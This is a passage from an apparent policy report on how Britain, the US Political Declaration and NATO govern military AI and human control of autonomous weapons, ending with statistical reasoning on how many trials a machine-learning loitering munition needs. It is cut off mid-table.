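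Systems bought from suppliers raise similar problems. Pollard (2025), then minister of state, said in answer to a parliamentary question headed *Defence: Artificial Intelligence* that JSP 936 holds externally acquired AI to the same standards as the ministry's own. *Laying the Groundwork* found a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms and for experts who could help assure such systems. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) likewise recommends that the ministry become a better-informed customer and redesign its contracts to suit AI. The same standards may provide less assurance if a supplier controls the evidence.

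### The 2026 review

JSP 936 requires its text to be reviewed at least every two years. The review was due by November 2026, counting from the version published in November 2024. The ministry had already issued the text internally by May 2024, so the deadline may have been earlier. No newer version was publicly known in early December 2026, but the rule doesn't require a new edition, so the ministry may have reviewed the text without changing it.

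A wider revision may be coming. In June 2026 the defence secretary and the ministry's other leaders promised a new strategic approach to AI and said they would develop the ministry's "legal and ethical framework" for AI, in an open letter titled *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). The letter doesn't mention JSP 936, so it is unclear whether the framework would replace it. Most of the letter is about speed, and it sets up a taskforce whose work includes swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems.

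The politicians in charge have changed since then. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that John Healey resigned as defence secretary that summer and that Dan Jarvis briefly succeeded him before Wes Streeting took over. Andy Burnham also replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

### Parliament and the critics

In December 2023, before JSP 936 came out, the House of Lords committee report *Proceed with Caution* urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of their life. The government didn't adopt a definition in its reply, and JSP 936 describes autonomous systems in general terms without defining an autonomous weapon. JSP 936 goes some way towards the second request by requiring human involvement throughout a system's life. A House of Commons report dealt with AI expertise in defence, and *Laying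 the Groundwork* refers readers to the government's reply for details of the training and central guidance meant to improve that expertise.

Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones, is much more critical. In *Killing By Code*, it quotes the ministry's assurance that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and its requirement for context-appropriate human involvement. The group calls the requirement "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says it is impossible to know how the policy will work in practice.

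The ministry's answer is, in effect, the cover note's argument that the right form of control differs from system to system. JSP 936 gives the phrase some content by requiring every project to state where people are involved and who is accountable. An official with the munition's file could find out what human control meant for that weapon. The criticism is stronger from the public's point of view, because the public cannot see the file.

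Other critics want firmer rules. Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for investment in safeguards such as mandatory testing and transparency about implementation. JSP 936 already requires project teams to do much testing, but the requirement is internal and teams may be able to tailor it.

Cole and Wilkinson also describe an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine. Under paragraph 113 of JSP 936, the RAISO must be satisfied that foreign data meets British policy. Combat data could make the munition better at recognising camouflaged tanks, but the RAISO would still have to find out how the Ukrainians collected and labelled the data, which they may have done during a battle.

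Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If the criticism is right, JSP 936's risk ratings are also less reliable. A team might rate search mode as moderate risk because it expects operators to prevent most wrongful attacks. If the team were mistaken, the ministry would need records of wrongful attacks to find out.

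## What the 2023 Political Declaration commits states to do

Britain and the United States have also made promises to other governments in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page text that the US government launched in February 2023 and revised that November. The final version lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" take. It ends with firmer commitments that endorsing states "will" implement the measures, make their support public and release "appropriate information" about their progress. The declaration has no inspectors, reporting deadlines or complaints procedure.

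Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration applies to military software for payroll, recruitment and intelligence as well as to weapons. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and Chris Jenks was a legal adviser to the US Army. The wide scope helps explain why the measures are so general, since the same sentence about testing has to suit both a missile and an accounting program.

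The declaration also defines AI broadly, covering any machine that performs tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the United States gave as examples the Patriot air-defence system and the computers that aimed ships' guns in the Second World War. On that reading, an autonomous weapon with simple, hand-written software falls within the declaration.

### What a state would have to show

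Suppose a country with no treaty duty to review new weapons endorses the declaration and then buys the loitering munition, including its search mode. The table lists what evidence the country might need for each measure, who could check that evidence, and the closest rule in Directive 3000.09 or in the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive applies to weapons.

| Measure | Evidence of compliance | Who could check | Closest US rule |
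|---|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | Principles, and orders that put them into effect | Outsiders, if the state publishes them | The five AI principles |
| B. Use AI lawfully | A legal review or another suitable step | The state | Legal reviews at both stages |
| C. Senior oversight | Records of what senior officials examined | The state | The senior review |
| D. Minimise unintended bias | Almost any step against bias | Nobody: too general | "Equitable" principle |
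| E. Appropriate care | Unclear | Nobody: too general | Duty to use weapons with appropriate care |
| F. Auditable methods | Design and data records that an auditor can follow | The state | "Traceable" principle |
| G. Training | Course records and tests of users' judgment | The state | Training check before fielding |
| H. Well-defined uses | A written purpose and a design that fits it | The state | "Reliable" principle |
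| I. Testing | Results from before and after fielding | The state | Testing rules |
| J. Safeguards against failure | Trials in which the safeguards work | The state | "Governable" principle; the rule on stopping or asking an operator |

Outsiders could therefore check little beyond whether a state has endorsed the declaration and whether it has published any principles or other information. Some governments also publish their procedures, as the Pentagon does with its directive, so outsiders can confirm that a rule exists but not that anyone follows it.

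Measure B asks for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so a legal review is only an example of what a state might do. Steene and Jenks mention law-of-war training and a system for reporting violations as other possible steps. The buyer could train its operators and claim to comply without having a lawyer examine the munition. Britain couldn't do this, because Article 36 still applies to it.

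Measure C asks officials to "oversee" the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", but doesn't define "high-consequence". Steene and Jenks write that the measure calls for more than general oversight of a defence ministry, and give the US senior review as an example. To prove compliance, the buyer might produce minutes showing that a minister saw the test results and questioned the limits on search mode. The US directive goes further and requires officials to approve such systems.

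Measure G requires training that reduces automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its suggestions without thinking. A state could test whether the training works by showing trained soldiers a mixture of correct and false targets. If the munition's software marked 20 buses as armoured vehicles and the soldiers approved attacks on 18 of them, the training would have failed, even if every soldier had passed the course. The declaration doesn't require such a test or set a pass mark. Steene and Jenks expect users who understand a system's limits to be less prone to automation bias, but offer no evidence for this.

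The audit in measure F is internal. The records must be transparent to a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks confirm that the measure doesn't require access for anyone outside the defence establishment. The declaration therefore wouldn't entitle a parliamentary committee to see the munition's training data.

Measures H and I depend on each other, because testers need to know what a system is for. "Find one model of tank in open desert within 30 minutes" gives them much more to test than "defeat enemy armour". The declaration doesn't specify how narrow a use must be. The state should keep testing throughout the system's life and, if the software keeps learning, ensure that "critical safety features" haven't degraded. For the munition, this would include checking that it stays inside its search area after an update. Steene and Jenks think testing should be more rigorous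 when a failure would do more harm, but the declaration sets no error rate or number of trials.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The State Department unveiled the first version on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its twelve measures. The main differences from the final text are these:

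| Subject | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on their use | Dropped |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement them |
| Law | "Effective" steps to ensure that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate" steps; "only" dropped; new sentence on protecting civilians |
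| Senior oversight | "All" high-consequence AI | "All" dropped; officials must oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Audit | Auditable methods | Methods auditable by the state's own defence personnel |
| Training | Understand the system and make informed judgments | Same, with automation bias added |
| Stopping a system | Systems must have the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to deactivate them | These abilities become examples of possible safeguards |
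| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Dropped |

The change in the wording on stopping a system matters a good deal for weapons. If the munition had no radio link, nobody could deactivate it in flight, so it would have been hard to reconcile with the February text. Under the November text, the buyer could argue that a 30-minute timer was an appropriate safeguard. One argument for this flexibility is that automatic systems can react much faster than a person could. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct after a fault.

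The November text also no longer contains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central standard of the US directive. It still calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control" and for trained users who make "context-informed judgments". But none of its ten measures requires a weapon's design to let people exercise judgment over the use of force, so a state could follow them all and still field a weapon that would fail the first of the Pentagon's fourteen checks.

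The nuclear passage was the only one that required human control over a particular kind of decision. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it a central proposal. Steene and Jenks don't explain why it disappeared. Keeping it would have required nothing of most endorsing states, since they have no nuclear weapons.

Governments still disagree about the subject. A similar passage was the main reason China rejected the outcome document of the 2024 REAIM summit, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear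 weapons, so their votes don't prove that they want machines to make nuclear decisions.

Some of the November changes, such as the additions on automation bias and protecting civilians, made the text stronger. But a state no longer has to publish its principles, and the new promise to release "appropriate information" lets each government decide what is appropriate.

### Endorsements and meetings

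CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) reports that no other state publicly signed the February version. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the revised text, and the number reached 47 within weeks, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The softer wording may have helped, though American diplomats also had nine months to recruit supporters.

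According to the United States, the number of endorsing states later rose to 58 and was still 58 in March 2025. No later count was publicly known by early December 2026. The endorsing states include Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya. The South China Morning Post reported that China had not joined when the revised text came out.

The State Department held the first full meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. The states planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The groups met later that year, but they are not known to have published a common test or a form for reporting compliance. Just Security reported in February 2026 that the process stopped when the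 US administration changed in 2025.

### Where the Trump administration stands

The Trump administration did not disown the declaration at first. In its 2025 submission to the UN, the United States presented it as an American initiative and described its meetings as a forum for practical steps. In the same submission, the United States dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan and promised to resist restrictions that would hold back legitimate innovation.

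By that autumn, American diplomats had stopped mentioning the declaration in their main statements on military AI. The United States was one of five countries to vote against a UN resolution on the subject, which 167 supported. Its *Explanation of vote* called American practice the "gold standard" and cited the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and AI principles. It also welcomed engagement with other nations "outside the UN", which could include the declaration, but didn't mention the declaration by name. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) repeated the "gold standard" claim and didn't name the declaration either.

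The United States also did not join the statement from the third REAIM summit in February 2026. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 states, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document.

No formal American withdrawal from the Political Declaration was publicly known by early December 2026, so the United States still seems to be an endorsing state. However, it no longer runs the meetings that were supposed to put the measures into practice. Its best evidence that it complies with measure C is the senior review. If the update the White House ordered weakened that review, other endorsing states could complain, but they would struggle to prove a breach because the measure requires only oversight.

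The administration still prefers voluntary texts to binding ones. At UN talks in November 2026, it wanted five years to develop non-binding guidelines on AI weapons, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement, as Bessent described it, goes further than the declaration on human involvement and includes China, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching on a system.

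### Whether a voluntary text changes practice

Campaigners for a treaty disliked the declaration from the start. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, reports that an official of Stop Killer Robots called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. The campaign was partly concerned that governments could sign a weak text instead of negotiating a strong one. That hasn't obviously happened. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, by the campaign's own count, 130 countries favour a binding agreement.

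Supporters reply that armed forces are adopting AI now and need advice sooner than a treaty could provide it. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that many are deploying it with haphazard policies or none. A small defence ministry that had just bought the munition could use the ten measures as a checklist and ask more experienced governments how they run their tests. It would be more likely to get candid answers in a working group than in treaty negotiations. Horowitz helped produce the 2023 US directive, so he isn't a neutral judge of this approach, but the argument is plausible.

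There is good evidence that the wording of such texts spreads. The declaration's measure on bias came from the Pentagon's 2020 principles and closely resembles one of NATO's, as Steene and Jenks point out. It is much harder to show that the declaration changed what armed forces do. Britain's JSP 936 covers most of the same subjects, but the policy behind it dates from 2022, a year before the declaration. No state is publicly known to have started reviewing weapons, or to have redesigned or rejected one, because it endorsed the declaration.

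A binding treaty wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of verification, since Article 36 is binding and states can still keep their reviews secret. But a treaty would depend less on one government's enthusiasm. The declaration's meetings stopped within about a year of the first one because the country that organised them lost interest.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits, which middle powers have led, could take over some of the declaration's practical work. That would keep officials talking without waiting for Washington. But after the 2026 summit, RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, thought it unclear whether there would be another.

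## NATO's principles and its planned certification standard

The Political Declaration lost momentum when the United States stopped running its meetings. NATO depends less on one government's interest because it has a permanent headquarters and standing committees. It has also written common military standards for decades, such as those for rifle ammunition, so that allied troops can use each other's supplies. In 2021 its members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, and a year later they set out to turn these into a certification standard. NATO planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but no finished version was publicly known by early December 2026.

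### The six principles

In the public summary of its 2021 AI strategy, NATO commits itself and its members to following the principles at every stage of an AI system's life. The principles apply to all types of AI, but the summary doesn't define AI or mention autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether the principles cover a weapon that runs on simple, hand-written rules.

| Principle | What it asks | What it could mean for human control of the munition's search mode |
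|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in line with national and international law | Nothing directly, though lawyers may make some form of control a condition of lawful use |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility | A named person answers for each attack |
| Explainability and traceability | AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks at NATO or national level | Operators and reviewers can find out why the munition picks a vehicle |
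| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing and assurance throughout the system's life | The munition behaves predictably enough for the choice of search area to matter |
| Governability | Appropriate interaction between people and machines; ways to detect unintended consequences and respond to unintended behaviour | An operator can notice a mistake and call off the attack |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data | Little, unless skewed training data causes errors that operators don't expect |

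Five of NATO's six AI principles closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles, and NATO added the sixth, lawfulness. The Pentagon requires personnel to exercise judgment. NATO's slightly weaker wording doesn't specify whose judgment it means, although it then requires clear human responsibility. An army could meet the responsibility requirement by naming the officer who launched a munition, even if that officer had no way of knowing what was in the search area.

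NATO's governability principle comes closest to a rule on human control. It is firmer than the Political Declaration because, under it, AI applications "will allow for" steps against unintended behaviour. Deactivation is still only an example of such a step, so the munition's 30-minute timer might again count as a safeguard, even though it would help little if the munition began pursuing tractors in the second minute.

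None of the principles has a threshold. The summary calls them a "baseline" for allies, some of which already had principles of their own. They don't override any national obligation. NATO also promised to carry out risk or impact assessments before deploying AI, but this promise covers only NATO itself.

### The Review Board and its standard

On 13 October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI, including quality controls and risk mitigation. Each member country nominates one person to the board from government, academia, the private sector or civil society.

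The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) expected the standard to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. Responsibility, the principle that mentions judgment, wasn't one of the three it named. This may have been a practical choice, because it is much easier to test whether an off switch works than whether an officer's judgment was sound.

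The certification would be a "process standard", according to NATO's summary of the board's founding document. Such a standard sets out how an organisation should work, not how well its product must perform. For example, a factory can be certified to ISO 9001, the widely used process standard for quality management, and still make a badly designed product. For the loitering munition, a process certificate might show that the developers had analysed likely errors, run trials with soldiers and kept records, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the soldiers had managed to stop a mistaken attack.

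Under the founding document, only NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies, together called the NATO Enterprise, would have to meet the standard "once issued". Until then, the people in charge of their AI projects would periodically assess themselves against the principles. Member states could choose to use the board's toolkits. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

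Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, described a somewhat stronger board in Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, saying that it sets limits as well as giving guidance and helping allies exchange information. It may set such limits for NATO's own projects, but its founding document gives it no power to set them for a national weapon.

### What became of the standard

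The later documents suggest that the plan became less ambitious. In a set of slides titled *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed the alliance's main policies on new technology from 2021 to 2024. The list included the creation of the board but not the certification standard, although the standard's deadline had passed five months earlier. The slides described the board's task as producing "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices".

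In July 2024, seven months after the standard was due, the allies revised their AI strategy and kept all six principles. NATO's public summary doesn't mention the board or its standard, but lists a "growing range" of standards, assessment templates and review processes among the desired outcomes. The alliance was still planning the groundwork for a standard. According to the summary, NATO needs to understand better which testers and certification bodies are available, so that it can develop a "baseline recommendation" of best practices in testing and certification.

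The board still exists. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page updated on 30 November, calls it the focal point of the alliance's efforts on responsible AI, but the page's description of the board doesn't mention a certification standard. The principles are also still in use. The NATO Innovation Fund, which invests allied governments' money in start-ups, appended them to its responsible investment strategy (NIF, 2026). No self-assessment or finished toolkit from the board seems to be publicly available.

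NATO isn't known to have explained the delay or dropped the standard, and it may have finished a version for internal use. Its own documents suggest some likely difficulties. Nguyen's slides describe AI as "still a black box" and list as a main challenge that technology is developing faster than rules and standards. The revised strategy discusses generative AI at length, which became widely available only after the ministers had ordered the standard. A certificate written for software that recognises vehicles in photographs would not easily suit a general-purpose model that can write code and plan operations.

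Allies who want practical guidance could consult the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of interactive online guides for programme managers. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had published or was preparing versions for several audiences, including foreign allies. These are US guides, and using one wouldn't give a weapon any status within NATO.

### Who could certify a weapon

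No weapon is publicly known to have received a NATO certificate for responsible AI. If the board finished its standard, NATO bodies could apply it to their own software, while each government would decide whether to apply it to weapons. The 2021 principles refer to "NATO and/or national certification procedures", which allows either.

The revised strategy gives a possible role to test centres affiliated with DIANA, the alliance's programme for developing new defence technology. It states that Allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the principles. Such a centre could run the munition's trials and report the results, but the public summary describes no power to stop a government from fielding a munition that did badly.

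NATO has since turned to approvals meant to speed up purchases. Its 2025 Rapid Adoption Action Plan aims to get new technology into allied forces within 24 months, partly by creating "NATO standards of approval" that build trust and make investment less risky. At the 2026 Ankara summit, the allies announced more than $40 billion in spending on counter-drone equipment over five years, along with a marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible".

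A base-defence gun like the one in the American example could be sold in the marketplace. Buyers would want to know whether it hits drones and accepts data from an ally's radar, and the tests may well concentrate on that. NATO's description of the marketplace doesn't mention human control. Unless the tests cover human control, a buyer couldn't tell from the label whether a soldier has enough time to stop the gun from firing at a friendly aircraft.

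### Using each other's weapons

NATO relies on national reviews because it owns few weapons. It has a fleet of radar planes and a few surveillance drones, but almost all the weapons and the troops who use them belong to its members. Governments lend forces to NATO operations and often set conditions on how they can be used. Governments also have the legal duties, which differ among members because the United States and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I.

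Suppose a British officer commands a NATO battlegroup that includes an American company armed with the loitering munition. The Pentagon has approved search mode for open country. The British officer may not know what error rate the American officials accepted, or how old they assumed the reconnaissance video would be. British policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, so somebody has to work out whether the American procedures provide it. If a Dutch drone supplies the video, it is also possible that neither government has reviewed the drone and the munition together.

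A shared standard could make this much easier. The allies could state a weapon's limits in the same terms and test it against the same decoys and jamming. British reviewers could then start from the American results and focus on how the British use differed. A common command for calling off an attack would also help, because the first person to notice a mistake might belong to another country's army.

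A process standard would be of limited use for this purpose, though. The officer needs to know how often the munition confuses tanks with farm vehicles in the terrain ahead, and a certificate that the developers followed good procedures wouldn't include that rate. The United States might refuse to share the rate with all 31 allies, since an enemy who learned what confuses the software could exploit that weakness.

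A common certificate could also weaken national checks. NATO decides by consensus, which tends to favour requirements that every government can already meet, and a small defence ministry might treat the certificate as a substitute for its own review. A ministry bound by Article 36 couldn't lawfully do this, but it could still accept another country's evidence without examining it closely.

### The research group's method

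The most detailed attempt to make human control testable came from HFM-330, a task group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which brings together scientists from member and partner countries. The group spent four years on the subject. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, describes the method. The ministry sponsored their work, but they note that it isn't British policy.

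Under the group's working description, people have control when they can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", either to achieve an effect or to prevent an unwanted one. The description builds on six dimensions from an earlier NATO team, each of which is a matter of degree.

| Dimension | What it covers | A question about search mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the user | Can the operator delay or redirect an attack, or only cancel it? |
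| Ability to affect the system | Means of changing its behaviour, live or through limits set in advance | Can the operator shrink the search area after launch? |
| Time | Time to take in information, decide and act | How long is there between the alert and the impact? |
| Understanding of the situation | An accurate picture of events | What has moved into the area since the last video? |
| Understanding of the system | Its state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its choices | Does the operator know that satellite navigation has failed? |
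| Prediction | Foreseeing its behaviour in different conditions | Can the operator tell what it will do among burnt-out vehicles? |

This separates things that a phrase such as "human in the loop" combines. An operator might have a working cancel button and 20 seconds to use it but not know which vehicle the munition has chosen. Boardman and McNeish describe this problem as "nominal" control, in which people are included mainly to satisfy a policy and have little influence. The person may then take the blame for a decision the machine effectively made.

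For each dimension, the task group drafted example requirements that a project could use to design a system and decide whether to accept it. One is that the system must provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. A project team would replace the bracketed words with a measurable figure and devise a test, probably with real users in a simulator or on a range. For search mode, the team might require at least 15 seconds' warning and trials in which nine in ten soldiers cancel a mistaken attack.

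Another requirement, which addresses a weakness of loitering munitions, is that before a system acts without supervision, people must have enough information to understand what the situation will likely be while it does so. An hour-old video might accurately show the valley at launch but still fail this test if a road through the valley fills with refugees every evening.

The method's main limitation is that its example requirements leave the figures blank. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as something unambiguous and testable or measurable, and the examples don't meet that definition until somebody fills in the figures. Trials can help to show whether 15 seconds is enough, but the answer also depends on how many mistaken attacks to tolerate, which the method leaves each project to decide. Even so, reviewers can challenge a written figure more easily than a word like "appropriate".

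The method also assigns work at every stage of the weapon's life. Law, policy and military culture set the conditions. Designers divide tasks between people and the machine, and regularly check whether a change has reduced human involvement. Testers assess both control and performance across the full range of intended uses. Before a mission, commanders and operators train for the particular place and enemy and set limits. During the mission, they either supervise the weapon or rely on those limits. A debrief afterwards covers any mistakes, misuse and loss of control, and the findings go back to the designers.

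Control set in advance is a legitimate part of this scheme, as it is of British policy. Boardman and McNeish argue that when live supervision is impossible, planners must think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand. That puts a heavy burden on the planners of a 30-minute search, who can't foresee everything that might drive into the box.

The group's final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. One section covers how meaningful human control relates to NATO's principles, and one scenario involves an armed ground robot. The report offers 17 possible methods for ensuring control, ranging from design guidelines and measures of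 situational awareness to organisational training. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the researchers stress that no single solution suits every system and hope that the methods will lead to further research.

The report also presents a "bowtie" model, which links the individual operator and machine to organisations and society. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter by several of the group's members, set out such a model before the final report appeared. The model is a way of thinking about how different controls affect each other, and it isn't a test that a weapon can pass or fail.

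Boardman and McNeish name two problems that need more work. One is how to reassess control quickly in the field when the enemy, the terrain or the chain of command changes. The other is that people may control each system adequately on its own but lose control when several work together. An operator who can supervise one munition may be unable to supervise 12, especially if another ally's software determines where they go.

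## Testing whether a machine-learning weapon is predictable and reliable

Officials in both countries rely on test results to judge whether a weapon is safe and whether people can control it. Those results are harder to obtain and easier to misread when a weapon's behaviour comes from machine learning. In search mode, the loitering munition would use software trained on pictures to recognise one model of tank. An older weapon might instead follow a rule that a programmer wrote, such as attacking any radar whose signal matches an entry in a stored library.

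### Why learned software is harder to test

An engineer can read the radar rule, trace it back to a requirement and test signals on either side of each limit. The tank recogniser contains no such rule, and nobody can point to the lines of code that distinguish a tank from a bulldozer. Its developers label many pictures, and a training program adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that engineers often can no longer trace requirements to the detailed software at this stage (paragraph 139).

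The software may also depend on the wrong clue. If the training pictures came from one exercise and most showed tanks raising dust, the software might respond partly to the dust. It would then do well on more pictures from that exercise but badly on pictures of parked tanks.

Testers can't solve this by trying every input. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of these are noise, but the combinations of light, angle, mud, damage and camouflage on a real battlefield are also too numerous to list. With the radar rule, testers can reasonably assume that a signal halfway between two tested signals will produce the same result. That assumption is unsafe for learned software, which can be right about two pictures and wrong about a third that a person can barely tell apart from them.

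Conditions change after testing, for example when snow falls or the enemy repaints its tanks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that AI models commonly depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. It also says that training twice on the same data can produce different models. A good test result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both were trained on the same images.

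The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester when any system acts without human control. A soldier who picks out each vehicle can notice something odd at the time, but the testers of search mode have to anticipate it months earlier.

### What the tests must cover

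Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so the army would have to test both of the munition's modes. The section requires realistic trials and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unprogrammed behaviour that arises when simpler parts interact. Suppose each munition breaks off its attack when another is closer to the same tank. Two munitions at equal distances might both keep breaking off until their batteries run out. That would be harmless, but a similar interaction could push a munition out of its search area.

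The 2024 manual adds detailed rules about data. Developers use one set of pictures to train the software, another to tune it and a third to check the finished model. Testers must also keep an independent set that the developers never receive. This set must allow for faulty inputs and include unfamiliar examples, because a picture from the same exercise as the training pictures is an easier test than one from a new place.

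British rules centre on the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. For search mode, these might be open desert, daylight, light wind and a flight of no more than 30 minutes. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to test AI across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic unusual cases (paragraph 170), and to show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain (171). The munition might meet the second requirement by not attacking in a sandstorm.

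JSP 936 accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour, even in the conditions a system is designed for (74). If the army bought a civilian drone and armed it, the team would have to identify how military conditions differ from those the manufacturer designed for, and test the AI for any loss of performance (36). For example, a drone that inspects pipelines has probably never been deliberately jammed.

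A narrow domain makes testing easier because there are fewer conditions to cover. It also gives the commander a clearer idea of where the evidence applies. The army would prefer a wide domain, because a munition permitted only over dry, open desert in daylight is of little use in most wars.

### Whether any of the rules sets a number

None of the binding texts sets a pass mark for a machine-learning weapon. The directive leaves thresholds for risk and reliability to later work, and the manual names measurements but not the values a weapon must reach. Each programme defines these thresholds and values in its own requirements.

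Which measure a test uses can matter as much as the score. The manual requires test plans to include accuracy (the share of all answers that are correct), precision (the share of claimed targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the software finds). Suppose the munition's software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are the chosen model of tank. It marks 50 vehicles as targets and is right about 40 of them. Its accuracy is 98%, because it also correctly rejects 940 other vehicles, but software that never marked a target would still be 95% accurate. Its precision is only 80%, so one attack in five would hit the wrong vehicle.

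The Department of Defense also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI from the manual until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. If developers used it to teach the munition to search, the directive's testing duties would still apply, but the manual's procedures wouldn't cover that part of the software. JSP 936 covers both kinds of AI but has no separate test method for either.

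According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, the Pentagon's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and its guidebook on autonomous systems in September. The September guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive", so any figure in it would only be a recommendation.

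In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence explicitly declines to provide a scale of dependability (paragraph 6). Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. Teams must set performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate that the system meets them (paragraph 76). If the AI replaces an existing method, they may be able to argue that it is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (paragraph 77). This presumably allows a munition to do worse than artillery in some conditions if it does at least as well overall, even though people living where it does worse may not benefit from its results elsewhere.

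Officials could set a required level of reliability for each weapon and record why they chose it. A single level for all weapons would make little sense, because some mistaken shots do far more harm than others.

### How many trials the munition would need

Suppose the reviewers require that fewer than 1% of attacks in search mode be against the wrong target. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A munition that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 trials without a failure about 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials would be weak evidence that it meets the requirement.

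Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence. Here, this means that a munition with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. The number of trials must therefore satisfy

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 1%, the result is 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. For 0.1%, it is 2,995. If a single failure occurs, the army needs many more successes to support the same claim:

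| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
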